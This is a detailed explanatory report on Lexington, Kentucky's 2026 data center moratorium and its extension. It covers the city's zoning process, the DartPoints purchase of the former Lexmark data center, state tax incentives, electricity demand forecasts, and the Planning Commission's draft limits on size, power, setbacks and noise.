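# Lexington, Kentucky's data center moratorium and its extension to October 2027

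## Lexington's government, its zoning rules and data centers

On June 9, 2026, the Urban County Council of Lexington, Kentucky, voted unanimously to pause data center development in the city and the county around it. On October 8, the council voted 11 to 0 to extend the moratorium to October 31, 2027. Until then, officials may not accept or review development plans for data centers, or approve zoning changes or issue permits for them (Czar, *Lexington council extends data center moratorium*, 2026).

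### One government for city and county

Lexington, a city of roughly 320,000 people in the horse country of central Kentucky, merged its government with Fayette County's in 1974. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) describes the result as an "urban county government", a form close to the one that Louisville, the state's largest city, adopted for its own merger. One zoning ordinance therefore covers both downtown office blocks and horse farms, and a developer who wants more favorable rules would have to leave the county.

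The charter of the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government gives legislative power to a council of fifteen. Twelve members each represent a district, and voters across the county elect the other three. The council passes ordinances, adopts the budget and levies taxes. According to the government's *Elected officials*, the mayor presides over the council, breaks ties and makes appointments. The mayor also has a veto, which three-fifths of the council can override.

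The Planning Commission does much of the daily work on land use. Under the code of the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government, the mayor appoints its eleven members to staggered four-year terms, with the council's approval. At least two-thirds of them must be citizens who hold no city office or job, according to *Planning Commission 101* from Fayette Alliance, a local group that campaigns on land use.

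The Commission approves development plans, the drawings that set where buildings, parking and entrances go on a site. It only makes recommendations on zone changes, which the council decides. The moratorium had to cover more than zone changes because pausing those alone would have left the Commission free to approve plans for data centers wherever the ordinance already allowed them.

### Principal, conditional and prohibited uses

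The zoning ordinance divides the county into zones and lists the uses allowed in each. *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026), the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's public page on the subject, defines principal, conditional and prohibited uses. A principal use is a main use of land or a building that the zone permits outright. A conditional use needs special approval and must meet specific conditions meant to limit harm to the surroundings. The Board of Adjustment usually gives that approval, but the Planning Commission can do so when the request comes with a zone change. Any use not listed as principal or conditional is prohibited.

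One activity can fall into all three classes, depending on the zone. For example, a short-term rental whose host does not stay on the property is a conditional use in a single-family house in a residential zone, a prohibited use in two of the agricultural zones, and a principal use in apartment buildings in several business and mixed-use zones.

The city's short definition of a prohibited use omits two exceptions in Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's *Lexington City Zoning Code*. The code recognizes accessory uses, which are secondary to the main use of a property, such as a server room inside an office building. It also permits uses "substantially similar" to the ones it names. All other unlisted uses are prohibited, even if the code doesn't explicitly ban them.

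For years, Lexington's zoning ordinance listed "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use in several zones. In July 2026, planning staff said the entry predated today's large, resource-intensive facilities, according to LEX 18's *Lexington planners recommend approval of new data center zoning rules*. The older centers had worked much like professional offices, with little noise and few emissions. On October 22, the council voted to remove data centers as a principal use in six zones, as Czar reported in *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027* (2026).

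In principle, removing the entry is enough to prohibit the use, since the ordinance forbids what it does not list. But a developer with a small, quiet facility could argue that it is substantially similar to an office, quoting the staff's account of the older centers. If the ordinance defined data centers and set a rule for them, that argument would be harder to make.

### How the council changes the zoning text

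Zoning can change in two ways. A map amendment moves a particular property from one zone to another, while a text amendment changes the wording of the zoning ordinance and so applies across the county. The council chose a text amendment for data centers. Under the city's code, anyone may propose a text amendment. The Planning Commission has 60 days to vote on a proposal from the council and six months to vote on one from anybody else.

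The process begins when the council votes to initiate an amendment. The vote sends the proposal to the Planning Commission without changing any rule. State law requires this referral no matter who proposed the amendment (Kentucky Revised Statutes, section 100.211, as it stood in January 2025, reproduced by FindLaw).

Planning staff then notify the public. For a rule that covers the entire county, the minimum is one notice in the county's highest-circulation newspaper, between 7 and 21 days before the Commission's hearing. The code of the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government requires much more for a map amendment, or rezoning, including a notice posted on the property for 14 days and letters to the owners of all land within 500 feet.

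The staff study the proposal and give their recommendation to the Zoning Committee, a subcommittee of the Planning Commission. The committee sends its own recommendation to the full Commission, which is not bound by either one. In July 2026, the staff favored approving the first data center draft and the committee favored postponement, but the Commission endorsed a stricter version.

The Commission must hold at least one public hearing, at which residents may testify, and then recommend approval or disapproval and give its reasons. (The city's flowchart shows only approval.) The 60 days run from the date the Commission receives the proposal. City code lets the applicant, here the council, agree to more time. The state statute provides for such extensions for map amendments but not for text amendments, so only the city code would authorize a long delay by agreement.

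The council may act only after it receives the Commission's written recommendation. It can hold its own public hearing, and it gives the ordinance two readings before the final vote, normally at different meetings. The council can suspend its rules to move faster, as it did for the October extension.

Changing the wording of the zoning ordinance requires a majority of the council, whatever the Commission recommended. The Commission influences the wording through the reasons it gives and the drafting it does. It has more power over map amendments, where its recommendation takes effect unless a majority of the entire council votes to override it.

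All this takes months, and the old rules stay in force in the meantime. Without a moratorium, a developer could have applied under them during that time.

### Small, shared and hyperscale data centers

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Websites, online banking, hospital record systems and AI chatbots run in data centers. The computers work around the clock and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment. Some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water. Most sites also keep diesel generators in case the grid fails.

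The term "data center" covers very different facilities. At the small end, a company may offer colocation, renting out space, power and cooling to many customers, each with its own machines. A hospital or a regional bank might rent a few racks there instead of building its own computer room. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, typically built for a single cloud or AI company, and may occupy several buildings. Hyperscale centers prompted the first pause. As Niemeyer reported in *Kentucky's two largest cities take action to address concerns* (2026), Lexington and Louisville both moved on the same day in June to consider zoning rules for "power-intensive hyperscale data centers". Lexington's moratorium nonetheless applies to data centers of every size.

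Floor area is a poor guide to the difference, because newer chips do far more computing and produce far more heat in the same space. The industry measures size in megawatts instead. A megawatt is one million watts and measures the rate of electricity use, much as miles per hour measure speed. Megawatt-hours measure the total electricity used over time. A data center that draws a steady 50 megawatts uses 50 megawatt-hours every hour, or about 438,000 in a year.

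The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by electric utilities, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that a new large data center needs between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, about as much power as 80,000 to 800,000 homes. Fayette County has far fewer than 800,000 homes.

Lexington's test case falls between the two types. DartPoints, a data center company from Dallas, bought a former data center of the printer maker Lexmark in 2026. It originally had long-term plans to reach 50 megawatts there, WEKU (2026) reported. By EPRI's conversion, that is about as much electricity as 40,000 homes use. The company's lawyer, Jon Woodall, told the Planning Commission in July that DartPoints was not a hyperscale operator and did not want to be one, and he argued for a limit on capacity to keep such operators out. Fifty megawatts is half of EPRI's starting point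 for a large site, but it is a heavy load for one property in a city and twice the cap that the Commission later recommended. Planned capacity overstates the near-term load, however, because new data centers take several years to ramp up and usually peak well below their stated maximum, according to EPRI.

### AI and the national demand for electricity

AI is the main reason data centers have become a zoning question in places like Lexington. Training a large AI model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the finished model needs more computing for every answer. EPRI estimated in February 2026 that AI accounted for only 15% to 25% of the electricity data centers used, but that its share was rising quickly. Chips and software keep getting more efficient, but this also makes computing cheaper, which increases its use. EPRI doubts that efficiency can fully offset the growth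 of video, image and agent systems in the near term.

Developers have begun looking beyond the established data center regions for available land, large supplies of power and faster permits. Kentucky already has more than two dozen operating data centers, according to a count by the Kentucky Association of Counties that Czar cited, and many more projects are under consideration.

In their July report, Lexington's planning staff cited EPRI's current projection that data centers will account for 9% to 17% of US electricity demand by 2030. The projection comes from *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), which puts today's share at 4% to 5%. EPRI (2026) repeated the projection in a June paper on electric bills. LEX 18's account of the staff report refers to "energy demand", but EPRI's percentages are shares of electricity only, so they exclude, for example, gasoline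 and the gas burned in home furnaces.

The range is wide because it is uncertain how many planned projects developers will finish. EPRI's low case assumes that most of the data centers now under construction will be running by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The middle case, 13%, assumes that everything under construction opens, plus three-quarters of the advanced projects and a tenth of the early ones. The high case, 17%, assumes that every project under construction or in advanced planning opens, plus 30% of the early ones. That seems hard to reach, because data centers must wait for power lines and substations. But EPRI's forecasts have risen quickly. Its 2024 range was 4.6% to 9.1% (S&P Global, 2024), and the top of that range is roughly the bottom of the current one.

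*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, supports EPRI's range with a separate estimate. It projects that data centers will use 11.8% of the nation's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Berkeley Lab based its estimate on expected shipments of computer equipment, while EPRI counted building projects. The two estimates differ more in the amount of electricity than in the share. Berkeley Lab expects data centers to use 521 to 843 terawatt-hours in 2030 (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours), and EPRI expects roughly 380 to 790. The shares are similar because Berkeley Lab's figures imply a much larger national total, about 5,500 terawatt-hours compared with EPRI's 4,200 to 4,650.

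At least one newer forecast is higher. In July the research firm BloombergNEF projected data center demand of about 118 gigawatts (118,000 megawatts) by 2030, as Walton reported in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). EPRI's high case, roughly 790 terawatt-hours over the year, averages about 90 gigawatts. The two forecasts may not measure quite the same thing, so the gap could be smaller than it looks, but the staff's figure was, if anything, cautious.

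These forecasts can't be used to predict how much electricity Lexington's own data centers will use, because the load is very uneven across the country. Data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI names seven more states where the share could pass 20% by 2030, including neighboring Indiana but not Kentucky. In a single county, one or two large projects would affect electricity use more than the national trend.

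Any such project would depend on two private companies. Kentucky Utilities supplies most of Lexington's electricity, and Kentucky American Water supplies its water. A state regulator, the Kentucky Public Service Commission, sets their rates. The council controls data centers mainly by deciding where they may be built, how large they may be and what conditions they must meet.

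## Spring to June 2026: early draft rules, the Lexmark building sale and the first pause

The Planning Commission had already discussed draft limits on data centers twice when Lexington learned in early June that DartPoints had bought the former Lexmark data center. The limits came from planning work for an industrial park called Blue Sky.

### The Blue Sky proposals

According to *Proposed data center regulations part of Lexington development plan* (Snyder, 2026), Lexington brought Blue Sky inside its urban service boundary in 2023. The boundary separates land meant for city development from the farmland around it. TSW Design, an Atlanta planning firm, led the team that wrote the Blue Sky Small Area Plan, a guide to the park's development. The firm also drafted new rules for three zones: B-4 for warehouses, I-1 for light industry and I-2 for heavy industry. Those zones also exist elsewhere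 in the county, so the rules would apply well beyond Blue Sky.

On April 30, TSW's Caleb Racicot took the draft to a Planning Commission work session, according to The Lexington Times' *As Kentucky chases data centers, a Lexington draft would tell hyperscalers no*. The draft classified data centers smaller than 50,000 square feet as minor and larger ones as major. It would allow minor data centers as a conditional use in the B-4 and I-1 zones and prohibit major ones.

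Racicot had small users in mind, such as a University of Kentucky spinoff or a technology firm that needed computers on site. Even they would have to submit plans covering water and energy use, noise and the effect on transmission lines. The draft also called for almost a quarter mile between a data center and neighboring homes, and a planted strip to reduce the noise.

Hal Baillie, the principal planner on the project, told the commissioners that the city was already getting questions about data centers as a main use of land. Frank Penn, the Commission's senior member, asked what a large one would do for the community and warned against leaving any option open. Racicot replied that the consultants did not think large data centers belonged anywhere in Lexington.

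Commissioner Molly Davis brought up the water that data centers use for cooling. Penn then asked about the Royal Springs Aquifer, which runs under the northern half of Fayette County and supplies drinking water to neighboring Georgetown. Senior planner Eve Miller said that a committee makes recommendations on protecting the aquifer, but that the city had no written protections. The draft would have required developers to submit a water plan, but officials had no written groundwater standard for evaluating it.

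The consultants returned on May 21 with a stricter version. According to The Lexington Times' *Lexington planners tighten data-center cap with an equestrian buffer*, they had added a 1,000-foot buffer between data centers and land zoned Agricultural Rural outside the urban service boundary. Commissioner Judy Worth had suggested it because of the effect of noise on horse farms and riders. A square 20-acre industrial lot that shares an edge with such farmland would have no room for a data center, because each side of the lot is only about 930 feet long.

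The May version also counted a use as a data center only if it took up more than half of a site's floor area. The consultants wanted to exempt ordinary offices with small server rooms from the new rules.

Penn asked whether the ban on anything over 50,000 square feet would apply everywhere, and Racicot said it would apply countywide. But Snyder described it as a ban in industrial areas, and the amendment rewrote only three zones. Unless the final text also removed the old entry for data processing centers from every zone that had it, a large data center might still have been allowed in some zones.

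The Lexington Times used AI to draft its accounts of both sessions from automated transcripts, and it misspelled Racicot's name throughout. Its quotations may therefore be slightly inaccurate, but Snyder's interview with Racicot confirms the two size classes.

None of this had legal force yet. Baillie told the commissioners that adopting the Blue Sky plan would not adopt the draft rules, which needed a separate text amendment. Miller expected to file that amendment in June, so a council vote was likely in late summer or early fall.

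### State tax incentives and Fayette County

While Lexington's planners worked on limits for data centers, the state was offering tax breaks to attract them. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Purposes* (2024), the part of the law that explains the incentive, describes bringing data centers to Kentucky as of "paramount importance" to its economy.

The incentive, set out in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Exemption for certain data center equipment*, lets an approved company buy equipment for its project without paying the state's sales tax or its use tax, which applies to goods bought elsewhere for use in Kentucky. The exemption covers servers, software, cooling systems, substations and backup generators, and later replacements and upgrades. Electricity, office equipment and permanent building materials remain taxable. At Kentucky's 6% rate, a company that bought $100 million of servers would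 save $6 million, and would save again whenever it replaced them.

The exemption applied only in Louisville until a 2025 law, House Bill 775, opened it to the entire state, as the law firm Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Vastly Expands Data Center Tax Incentives* explains. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 154.20-220 to 154.20-229* sets the terms by population and names no county. The Lexington Times wrongly reported that the statute names Fayette as one of seven eligible counties. The seven names match a list of examples in Stites & Harbison's note, which may be where the mistake began.

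The statute covers Fayette County, but the highest investment minimum applies there. In a county of 100,000 people or more, the owner, operator or tenant of a data center must invest at least $450 million within five years of preliminary approval. The minimum is $100 million in counties with between 50,000 and 100,000 people, and $25 million in smaller ones. A $200 million data center could therefore qualify in neighboring Scott or Jessamine County but not in Lexington. For a company that only prepares a site for someone else's data center, by supplying power, water connections and security, the minimum is $150 million in any county.

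An old building can qualify, because the law covers companies that acquire, rehabilitate or expand one. But the law excludes projects that would replace data centers already in Kentucky. If DartPoints applied, state officials might have to decide whether its redevelopment of the Lexmark site was an expansion or a replacement. The company would also have to spend much more, since the $29 million purchase price is about 6% of the minimum for Fayette County.

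The Kentucky Economic Development Finance Authority, a state body, decides whether to grant the exemption under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Application, approval, and review process*. Lexington has no vote, but it can still use zoning to keep out a project that the state is willing to subsidize. The authority must consider the company's credit, the size of the investment and the project's chance of success. For a project of $450 million or more, the exemption can last 50 years, and the General Assembly's *Memorandum of agreement* allows a later owner to take it over with the authority's approval. If the company misses the minimum investment, it loses the exemption and must pay the tax it avoided.

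As of May 2026, the state had not approved any project for the exemption, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2026), so the exemption's cost in lost revenue was unknown.

That spring, state legislators had considered a bill that would have made data centers cover their own transmission and infrastructure costs. To keep the tax break, data centers would also have had to certify that they complied with local rules. The House passed the bill, sponsored by Representative Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon, but legislators removed the data center provisions on the last day of the session, as WKU Public Radio's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026) reported in April. DartPoints completed its purchase a month later.

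In August, Governor Andy Beshear signed an executive order requiring data center developers to pay their fair share of state, local and school taxes, according to Glasgow News 1's *Beshear signs data center related executive order* (2026). It is unclear how that requirement fits with Kentucky's data center tax exemption, since a governor cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (2026) contrasts Kentucky with a national trend away from such exemptions and cites New York, where the governor wants to repeal its exemption for large data centers.

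### The Lexmark building sale

DartPoints closed the purchase on May 15 for $29 million, according to *Lexmark data center sold to Dallas-based company* (Czar, 2026). The campus covers 29.5 acres on New Circle Road in north Lexington, and IBM and Lexmark both once used it as a data center. Its two buildings total about 343,000 square feet, including around 81,000 square feet of existing data center space with raised floors, which leave room underneath for cables and cooling air.

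DartPoints bought the property from GigaCloud Technology, not Lexmark, John (2026) reported in *DartPoints buys Lexington data center campus*. The property had been on the market for about six and a half months, according to Smiley Pete's *DartPoints acquires Lexington data center campus*.

In its May 27 announcement, DartPoints (2026) called the site "fully zoned for data center use" and pointed to a substation already on the property, which converts high-voltage electricity from transmission lines to a voltage the site can use. Building a new substation can take years. The zoning claim is plausible, given the ordinance's old entry for data processing centers. With that zoning, the company did not have to ask the council for a zone change before buying the land.

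Reports differ on how much power DartPoints wanted. The company announced 20 to 30 megawatts for an initial phase and up to 70 in the long term. Czar reported that the site "currently supports" 20 to 30 megawatts, but the company said only that its planning could achieve that range. WEKU also gave 70 megawatts as the long-term figure in June, but another WEKU report put the original long-term plan at 50. DartPoints may have reduced its plans after the announcement, or the lower number may be a mistake. Seventy megawatts is the better figure for what the company intended when it bought the site. That is about as much electricity as 56,000 homes use, by EPRI's conversion.

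DartPoints' lawyer later said the company was not a hyperscale operator, but the announcement's headline listed hyperscale demand among the markets the campus would serve, along with AI companies and ordinary businesses. Both statements could be true, since DartPoints rents space to other companies and could house a hyperscale customer's machines without becoming a hyperscale operator. The load and the noise would be much the same for neighbors whoever owned the computers.

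DartPoints planned for up to 200 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the computers. At 200 kilowatts each, 150 racks would use 30 megawatts and 350 racks would use 70. The racks would need only a small part of the 81,000 square feet, although power and cooling equipment would take up more of it. A 50,000-square-foot limit would therefore do little to restrict electricity use.

The company said it would cool the racks partly with air and partly with liquid piped directly to the chips. It said the system would be closed-loop and use little water.

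Another problem with the Blue Sky draft was that the May version, read literally, would not have counted this property as a data center until data center space filled more than half the campus's floor area, or roughly 171,000 square feet. The existing data center space was well over 50,000 square feet but made up only about 24% of the floor area. The consultants had written the test for offices with server rooms, but it would also have exempted this large, mostly empty campus.

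### How the city found out

DartPoints issued its announcement from Dallas twelve days after the sale closed, and it seems to have drawn little notice in Lexington. On June 3 the seller's real estate agency, Haymaker Company, posted the news on social media, according to LEX 18's *Lexmark data center on New Circle Road sells for $29 million*. Local radio stations covered it the next day. *Data center company plans to expand former Lexmark property* (Snyder, 2026) took the price from Haymaker's Facebook post.

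Liz Sheehan, the 5th District council member, said the council learned of the sale at the same time as everyone else. Mayor Linda Gorton's office also didn't know until the sale was complete, the Lexington Herald-Leader reported. A private sale of land that already has the right zoning doesn't require the city's approval, and the buyer and seller had no duty to tell the city in advance.

Still, some people in Lexington probably knew earlier. DartPoints said in its announcement that it was in contact with Kentucky Utilities, its sister company LG&E and "local economic development stakeholders". It did not name the stakeholders, who may have had no connection with the city government.

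Residents also objected to learning of the project so late. State Representative Adam Moore of Lexington, who heard from constituents almost at once, called the lack of transparency around data center projects a problem, according to LEX 18's *They want even more protections*. On Monday, June 8, residents met to organize against the project (Patel, 2026, *Community group holds strategy meeting in opposition to Lexington data center sale*). The council voted the next day.

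### The June 9 resolution

Sheehan introduced the moratorium at the council's meeting on June 9. The Lexington Times' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County* (2026) quotes the text, which stopped the city from doing three things:

1. accepting or processing a request to rezone any property, if the preliminary development plan showed a data center as the proposed use;
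2. accepting or reviewing a development plan for a data center in any zone;
3. issuing any permits, approvals or authorizations that a data center needed to operate, in any zone.

The words "in any zone" brought in land that already had the right zoning, as DartPoints said the Lexmark campus did.

In the motion, Sheehan gave reasons that applied to the entire county. Data center activity had increased across Kentucky in recent months, while Lexington's zoning ordinance neither defined data centers nor set rules for them. The city needed time to study how to regulate them, and the council needed time to amend its ordinances.

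The council suspended its rules to pass the resolution on the day it was introduced, according to WEKU's *Lexington enacts moratorium on data center development* (2026). The vote was unanimous, and no member spoke about the resolution beforehand. The moratorium would last until October 31, 2026, a little under five months.

Council members gave different reasons for acting so quickly. Sheehan said that the council had already expected to pass new rules by October and that the sale had sped up the timeline "just a little bit". Emma Curtis, who represents the 4th District, told Niemeyer that constituents had made clear they did not want the Lexmark site to expand, and that the council had acted on their concern. The Blue Sky drafts support Sheehan's point that work on new rules began before the sale. But those drafts had been moving through the Commission for weeks with no moratorium in place,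 and the council adopted one within a week of the sale becoming public, so Curtis's account explains the timing better.

The moratorium carried some legal risk. Cave City, in Barren County, also had one, and a developer had already sued the city over it.

### The effect on DartPoints

DartPoints had submitted nothing to the city by June 9, Sheehan said in LEX 18's *Lexington City Council unanimously passes a moratorium on new data center approvals*, so the moratorium would pause any permits it needed. A week later, WEKU's *Lexington residents speak out against plans for proposed data center* (2026) cited a Herald-Leader report saying that DartPoints could not operate the center at all because it had not applied for the necessary approvals before the pause began.

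Neither account specifies which approvals were missing. This matters because the campus already had raised floors and a substation, so the company might have tried to reopen part of it with little construction. The resolution made that difficult by banning permits needed for operation as well as construction. WEKU asked DartPoints how the moratorium would affect the project but included no answer in its June 9 report.

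The moratorium did not reverse the sale or change the land's zoning. DartPoints could keep designing the project, looking for customers and talking to Kentucky Utilities. If the pause had ended on October 31 without new rules, the company could have applied under the old ones. DartPoints therefore mainly faced a delay and the likelihood that stricter rules would apply by the time it could seek permits. Two weeks earlier, the company had described its planned opening dates as "aggressive".

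### The mayor's position

Mayor Gorton supported the moratorium in a statement on the day of the vote, saying that data centers "do not produce many jobs" and could raise utility costs for residents. Gorton wanted the community to have time to decide how to regulate them and favored "very tight controls", but did not call for a permanent ban.

The mayor also ruled out tax credits and other public incentives for the Lexmark project. "We have informed them that we will not support public incentives for this project," Gorton said, according to Smiley Pete. The city had evidently been in touch with DartPoints by then, but the June coverage gives no sign that the company had asked for money.

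The refusal means DartPoints should not expect help from the mayor's office, but the state could still grant the sales tax exemption without Lexington's consent. The $450 million minimum was probably a bigger obstacle to the exemption than the mayor's opposition.

### The order to write countywide rules

Alongside the moratorium, the council passed a resolution, also unanimously and without discussion, directing the Planning Commission to begin a zoning text amendment on data centers for all of Fayette County. District 1 council member Tyler Morton said in WUKY's *Lexington council places moratorium on data centers, passes city budget* (2026) that the purpose was to consider the benefits of data centers as well as their impacts before more projects went ahead.

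On June 11, the Planning Commission adopted the Blue Sky plan. The city was now preparing two sets of data center rules, one for its industrial zones and one for the entire county. Planning director Jim Duncan told Snyder that they were separate items but that the Commission would discuss them together. Staff would review the consultants' recommendations and work out how to apply them across the community. Duncan had no set date for the industrial zone changes, but the countywide amendment was on a faster schedule, with a public hearing on July 30.

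## June to September 2026: the draft zoning rules and how they were tightened

The city published its first countywide draft on June 25, sixteen days after the council asked for one. The planners could work quickly because they already had the Blue Sky proposals. They also had a model ordinance with rules on location, design and energy use, which Ashley Wilmes of the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, had presented at a public forum on June 15. Wilmes called it "a good starting place", WEKU reported.

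### The June draft

The draft was 20 pages long, according to WUKY's *Draft policy would ban any major data centers in Fayette County* (2026). It defined "data center," "major data center," "minor data center" and "server room." It kept the Blue Sky proposals' 50,000-square-foot line between major and minor data centers but extended the ban on major ones to every zone in the county. It also removed the old entry for data processing centers, so developers could no longer rely on that entry in zones the Blue Sky rules didn't cover.

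Press accounts differ on what counted as a major data center. *Lexington Planning Commission takes up data center proposal* (Czar, 2026) described the banned facilities as larger than 50,000 square feet "with one or more electrical substations", while LEX 18 and WUKY gave only the floor area. If a facility had to meet both conditions, a developer might have tried to avoid the ban by using an off-site substation. Either definition would have covered the DartPoints campus, which has more than 50,000 square feet of data center space and its own substation.

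Minor data centers would be a conditional use in the B-4 warehouse and I-1 light industrial zones, as in the Blue Sky proposals. No data center of any size could go on agricultural land. Applicants would have to submit plans covering noise, water conservation, energy use and the effect on the local power grid. The draft also regulated the location and operation of backup generators and required data centers to be at least 1,000 feet from sensitive sites such as homes and schools.

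These plans give officials information they would otherwise lack, and the board that grants a conditional use can make a company's promises binding. But the company proposes the figures, so it might promise to stay within 55 decibels at the property line. If the ordinance set no noise limit, officials would have to argue case by case that 55 was too loud.

Server rooms would need no special approval in certain business and professional office zones. They could occupy up to 10% of the floor area of the main use or 2,500 square feet, whichever was greater. A company in a 10,000-square-foot office could therefore use a quarter of its floor for servers. The 10% limit would apply once the main use exceeded 25,000 square feet.

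The 10 percent limit was much tighter than the May test, which exempted a site if data center space filled no more than half of it. Ten percent of the Lexmark campus would still be about 34,000 square feet. But the exemption was for rooms that support a business on the same site, and DartPoints planned to rent its space to other companies.

### The staff's reasons for approval

Planning staff gave four reasons for recommending the draft, according to LEX 18. One was that the new text would be clearer, because it would define data centers and drop outdated language. This was probably the least controversial reason, since even developers benefit from knowing which rules apply.

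The staff also argued that banning major data centers would protect residents from the facilities most likely to make noise, produce emissions, and use a lot of energy and water. They thought these facilities fit poorly with the job and land-use goals in the Comprehensive Plan, the city's long-term guide to growth. The June draft was weak here because it used floor area as a proxy for noise, emissions, and energy and water use, and set no limit on electricity.

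The staff said that, for minor data centers, the draft set "strict, enforceable criteria", gave the public a chance to take part and steered the facilities toward industrial areas. But Patrick Mason, director of the Lexington-Fayette County Environmental Commission, another city body, told the Planning Commission on July 30 that vague guidelines would not work and asked for "clear, enforceable performance metrics", according to WEKU's *Lexington residents pack public hearing on data centers. What are their concerns?* (2026).

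The remaining reason was that the staff saw no need to review server rooms individually, since they support businesses already on the site and stay in proportion to them. Without that exemption, a hospital or an engineering firm might have needed a conditional use permit for its own computers.

### The 60-day deadline

The council had given the Planning Commission 60 days to make a recommendation. July 30 was the 51st day after the council's vote, and the next public hearing on zoning items was on August 27, the 79th day. Postponing, as the Zoning Committee advised, would therefore have missed the deadline unless the council, which was in summer recess, agreed to more time or the Commission called a special meeting.

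Several commissioners complained about the schedule. Czar's *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington* (2026) quotes Frank Nickel as saying, "We are being rushed to make a recommendation within a 60-day period." Frank Penn pointed out that the council had given the Commission the same deadline for its data center and solar farm assignments, and said, "Don't blame us, blame the council." The City of Lexington's *Solar Energy in Lexington* shows that the Commission's solar work group first met on May 20, before the data center assignment arrived.

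Council member Emma Curtis disagreed that the Commission had lacked time. Curtis said that the draft had been public for more than a month and that the commissioners had already discussed it at a work session. Curtis promised to strengthen the rules when they reached the council, and to push for a longer moratorium if strong rules were not in place by October 31.

Curtis was right about the June draft, which residents had five weeks to read. But they had no comparable chance to study the numerical limits on power and noise, which the commissioners added at the end of the July 30 meeting, after about three hours of public comment and the Environmental Commission's presentation. Snyder, in *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers* (2026), called the changes "a flurry of last-minute additions".

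### What the Commission changed

The Commission voted that night to recommend the amended draft. The city later posted it as the August 2026 version.

| Subject | June draft | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | 50,000 square feet | 40,000 square feet |
| Electricity | Energy plan, no cap | 25-megawatt cap |
| Distance from homes, schools, daycares and health care facilities | 1,000 feet | 1,500 feet |
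| Noise | Noise plan | 30-decibel limit, 24 hours a day |
| Cooling | Water conservation plan | No evaporative cooling; closed-loop systems preferred |
| Other plans | Effect on the power grid | Decommissioning and stormwater plans added |

The changes on electricity, noise and cooling set numerical limits or bans where the June draft had relied on plans. This addressed the Environmental Commission's main complaint, though some of the new limits would be much easier to enforce than others.

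### Limits on size and electricity

The size limit is meant to keep out large industrial buildings. It is also the easiest limit to check, because planners can measure floor area on the drawings before construction. But both this limit and the power cap would have to apply to the whole site. Otherwise a developer could put several 40,000-square-foot buildings next to each other and treat each as a separate data center.

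The 25-megawatt cap limits data centers that fit heavy power use into a small floor area. A data center that reached both the power and floor-area limits would use 625 watts per square foot. Older data centers typically use far less, so they would reach the floor-area limit first. At the highest rack density DartPoints planned, 125 racks would use 25 megawatts, so a modern AI facility would reach the power cap first.

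Twenty-five megawatts is still a lot of power. Used constantly for a year, it comes to 219,000 megawatt-hours (25 megawatts × 8,760 hours). The University of Kentucky (2026) equates 100 megawatts with about 80,000 homes, the same ratio as EPRI's, so 25 megawatts would supply about 20,000. That is about 10,950 kilowatt-hours per home per year, close to the national average. Kentucky homes tend to use more, partly because many have electric heating. At 13,000 kilowatt-hours each, the same electricity would supply about 17,000 of them.

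How the city would check compliance depends on what the cap measures. Czar described it as a cap on electricity use, and Snyder as a cap on capacity. The city could check capacity before construction, from the ratings of the electrical equipment. To check use, it would need readings from the utility's meter, and under a cap on use, a company could install more equipment than it was allowed to run. The industry often gives a data center's size as the power available to its computers, leaving out cooling. If cooling and other equipment added 30%, a "25-megawatt" data center would draw 32.5 megawatts from the grid. A limit on peak demand at the meter would include that extra power.

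Rush County, Indiana (2026), drew up data center rules whose smallest class has the same 50,000-square-foot limit as Lexington's June draft, but also a 5-megawatt limit. The cap in Lexington's August draft would still allow five times as much power, in a smaller building. However, Rush County's rules call for only 200 feet between a small data center and neighboring homes.

### The 1,500-foot setback

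Distance protects neighbors mainly from noise, but also from generator exhaust and the sight of the building. Officials can check the distance on a map once the ordinance specifies where to measure from. On a large site, measuring from the property line rather than from the building or its cooling equipment could change the result by several hundred feet.

In open air, the extra 500 feet reduces noise by only about 3.5 decibels, a change most people would barely notice. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and going from 1,000 to 1,500 feet is less than a doubling.

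The effect on available land is much greater. A 1,000-foot circle around one house covers about 72 acres, and a 1,500-foot circle covers about 162. The circles around neighboring houses overlap, so the county would not lose land at that rate, but built-up areas may have few industrial lots left outside them. The setback could turn out to be the strictest rule in the draft. The city would need to map the B-4 and I-1 land that lies more than 1,500 feet from every protected use to find out.

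### The 30-decibel limit

Residents near data centers often complain about the constant hum of fans and cooling equipment, and a noise limit is the most direct response. But 30 decibels is extremely quiet, about the level of a whisper. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. The World Health Organization's 1999 guidelines on community noise recommend 30 decibels inside bedrooms at night and 45 decibels outside.

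Background noise outdoors in a city is nearly always louder than 30 decibels. A quiet residential street at night is often around 40, and a busy road can reach 70 during the day. If the background were 50 decibels and the data center's noise alone were 30, a sound meter would still read 50, because the data center would contribute only about 1% of the sound energy.

An inspector with a meter could therefore rarely prove that a company was violating the 30-decibel limit, or confirm that it was complying. The city could still apply the limit when it reviewed an application. An engineer could use the manufacturer's noise ratings for each fan and generator to calculate how much sound would reach the nearest home. The limit would then serve as a design standard, and the calculated noise level would depend heavily on the engineer's assumptions.

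The Rush County rules limit noise to 60 decibels during the day and 45 at night, measured at the property line in dBA, a scale adjusted for human hearing. Lexington's night limit would be 15 decibels lower, or about one thirty-second of the sound energy. If a data center produced 45 decibels at 1,500 feet, the noise would fall to 30 only about 1.6 miles away, although air, trees and buildings would shorten that distance somewhat.

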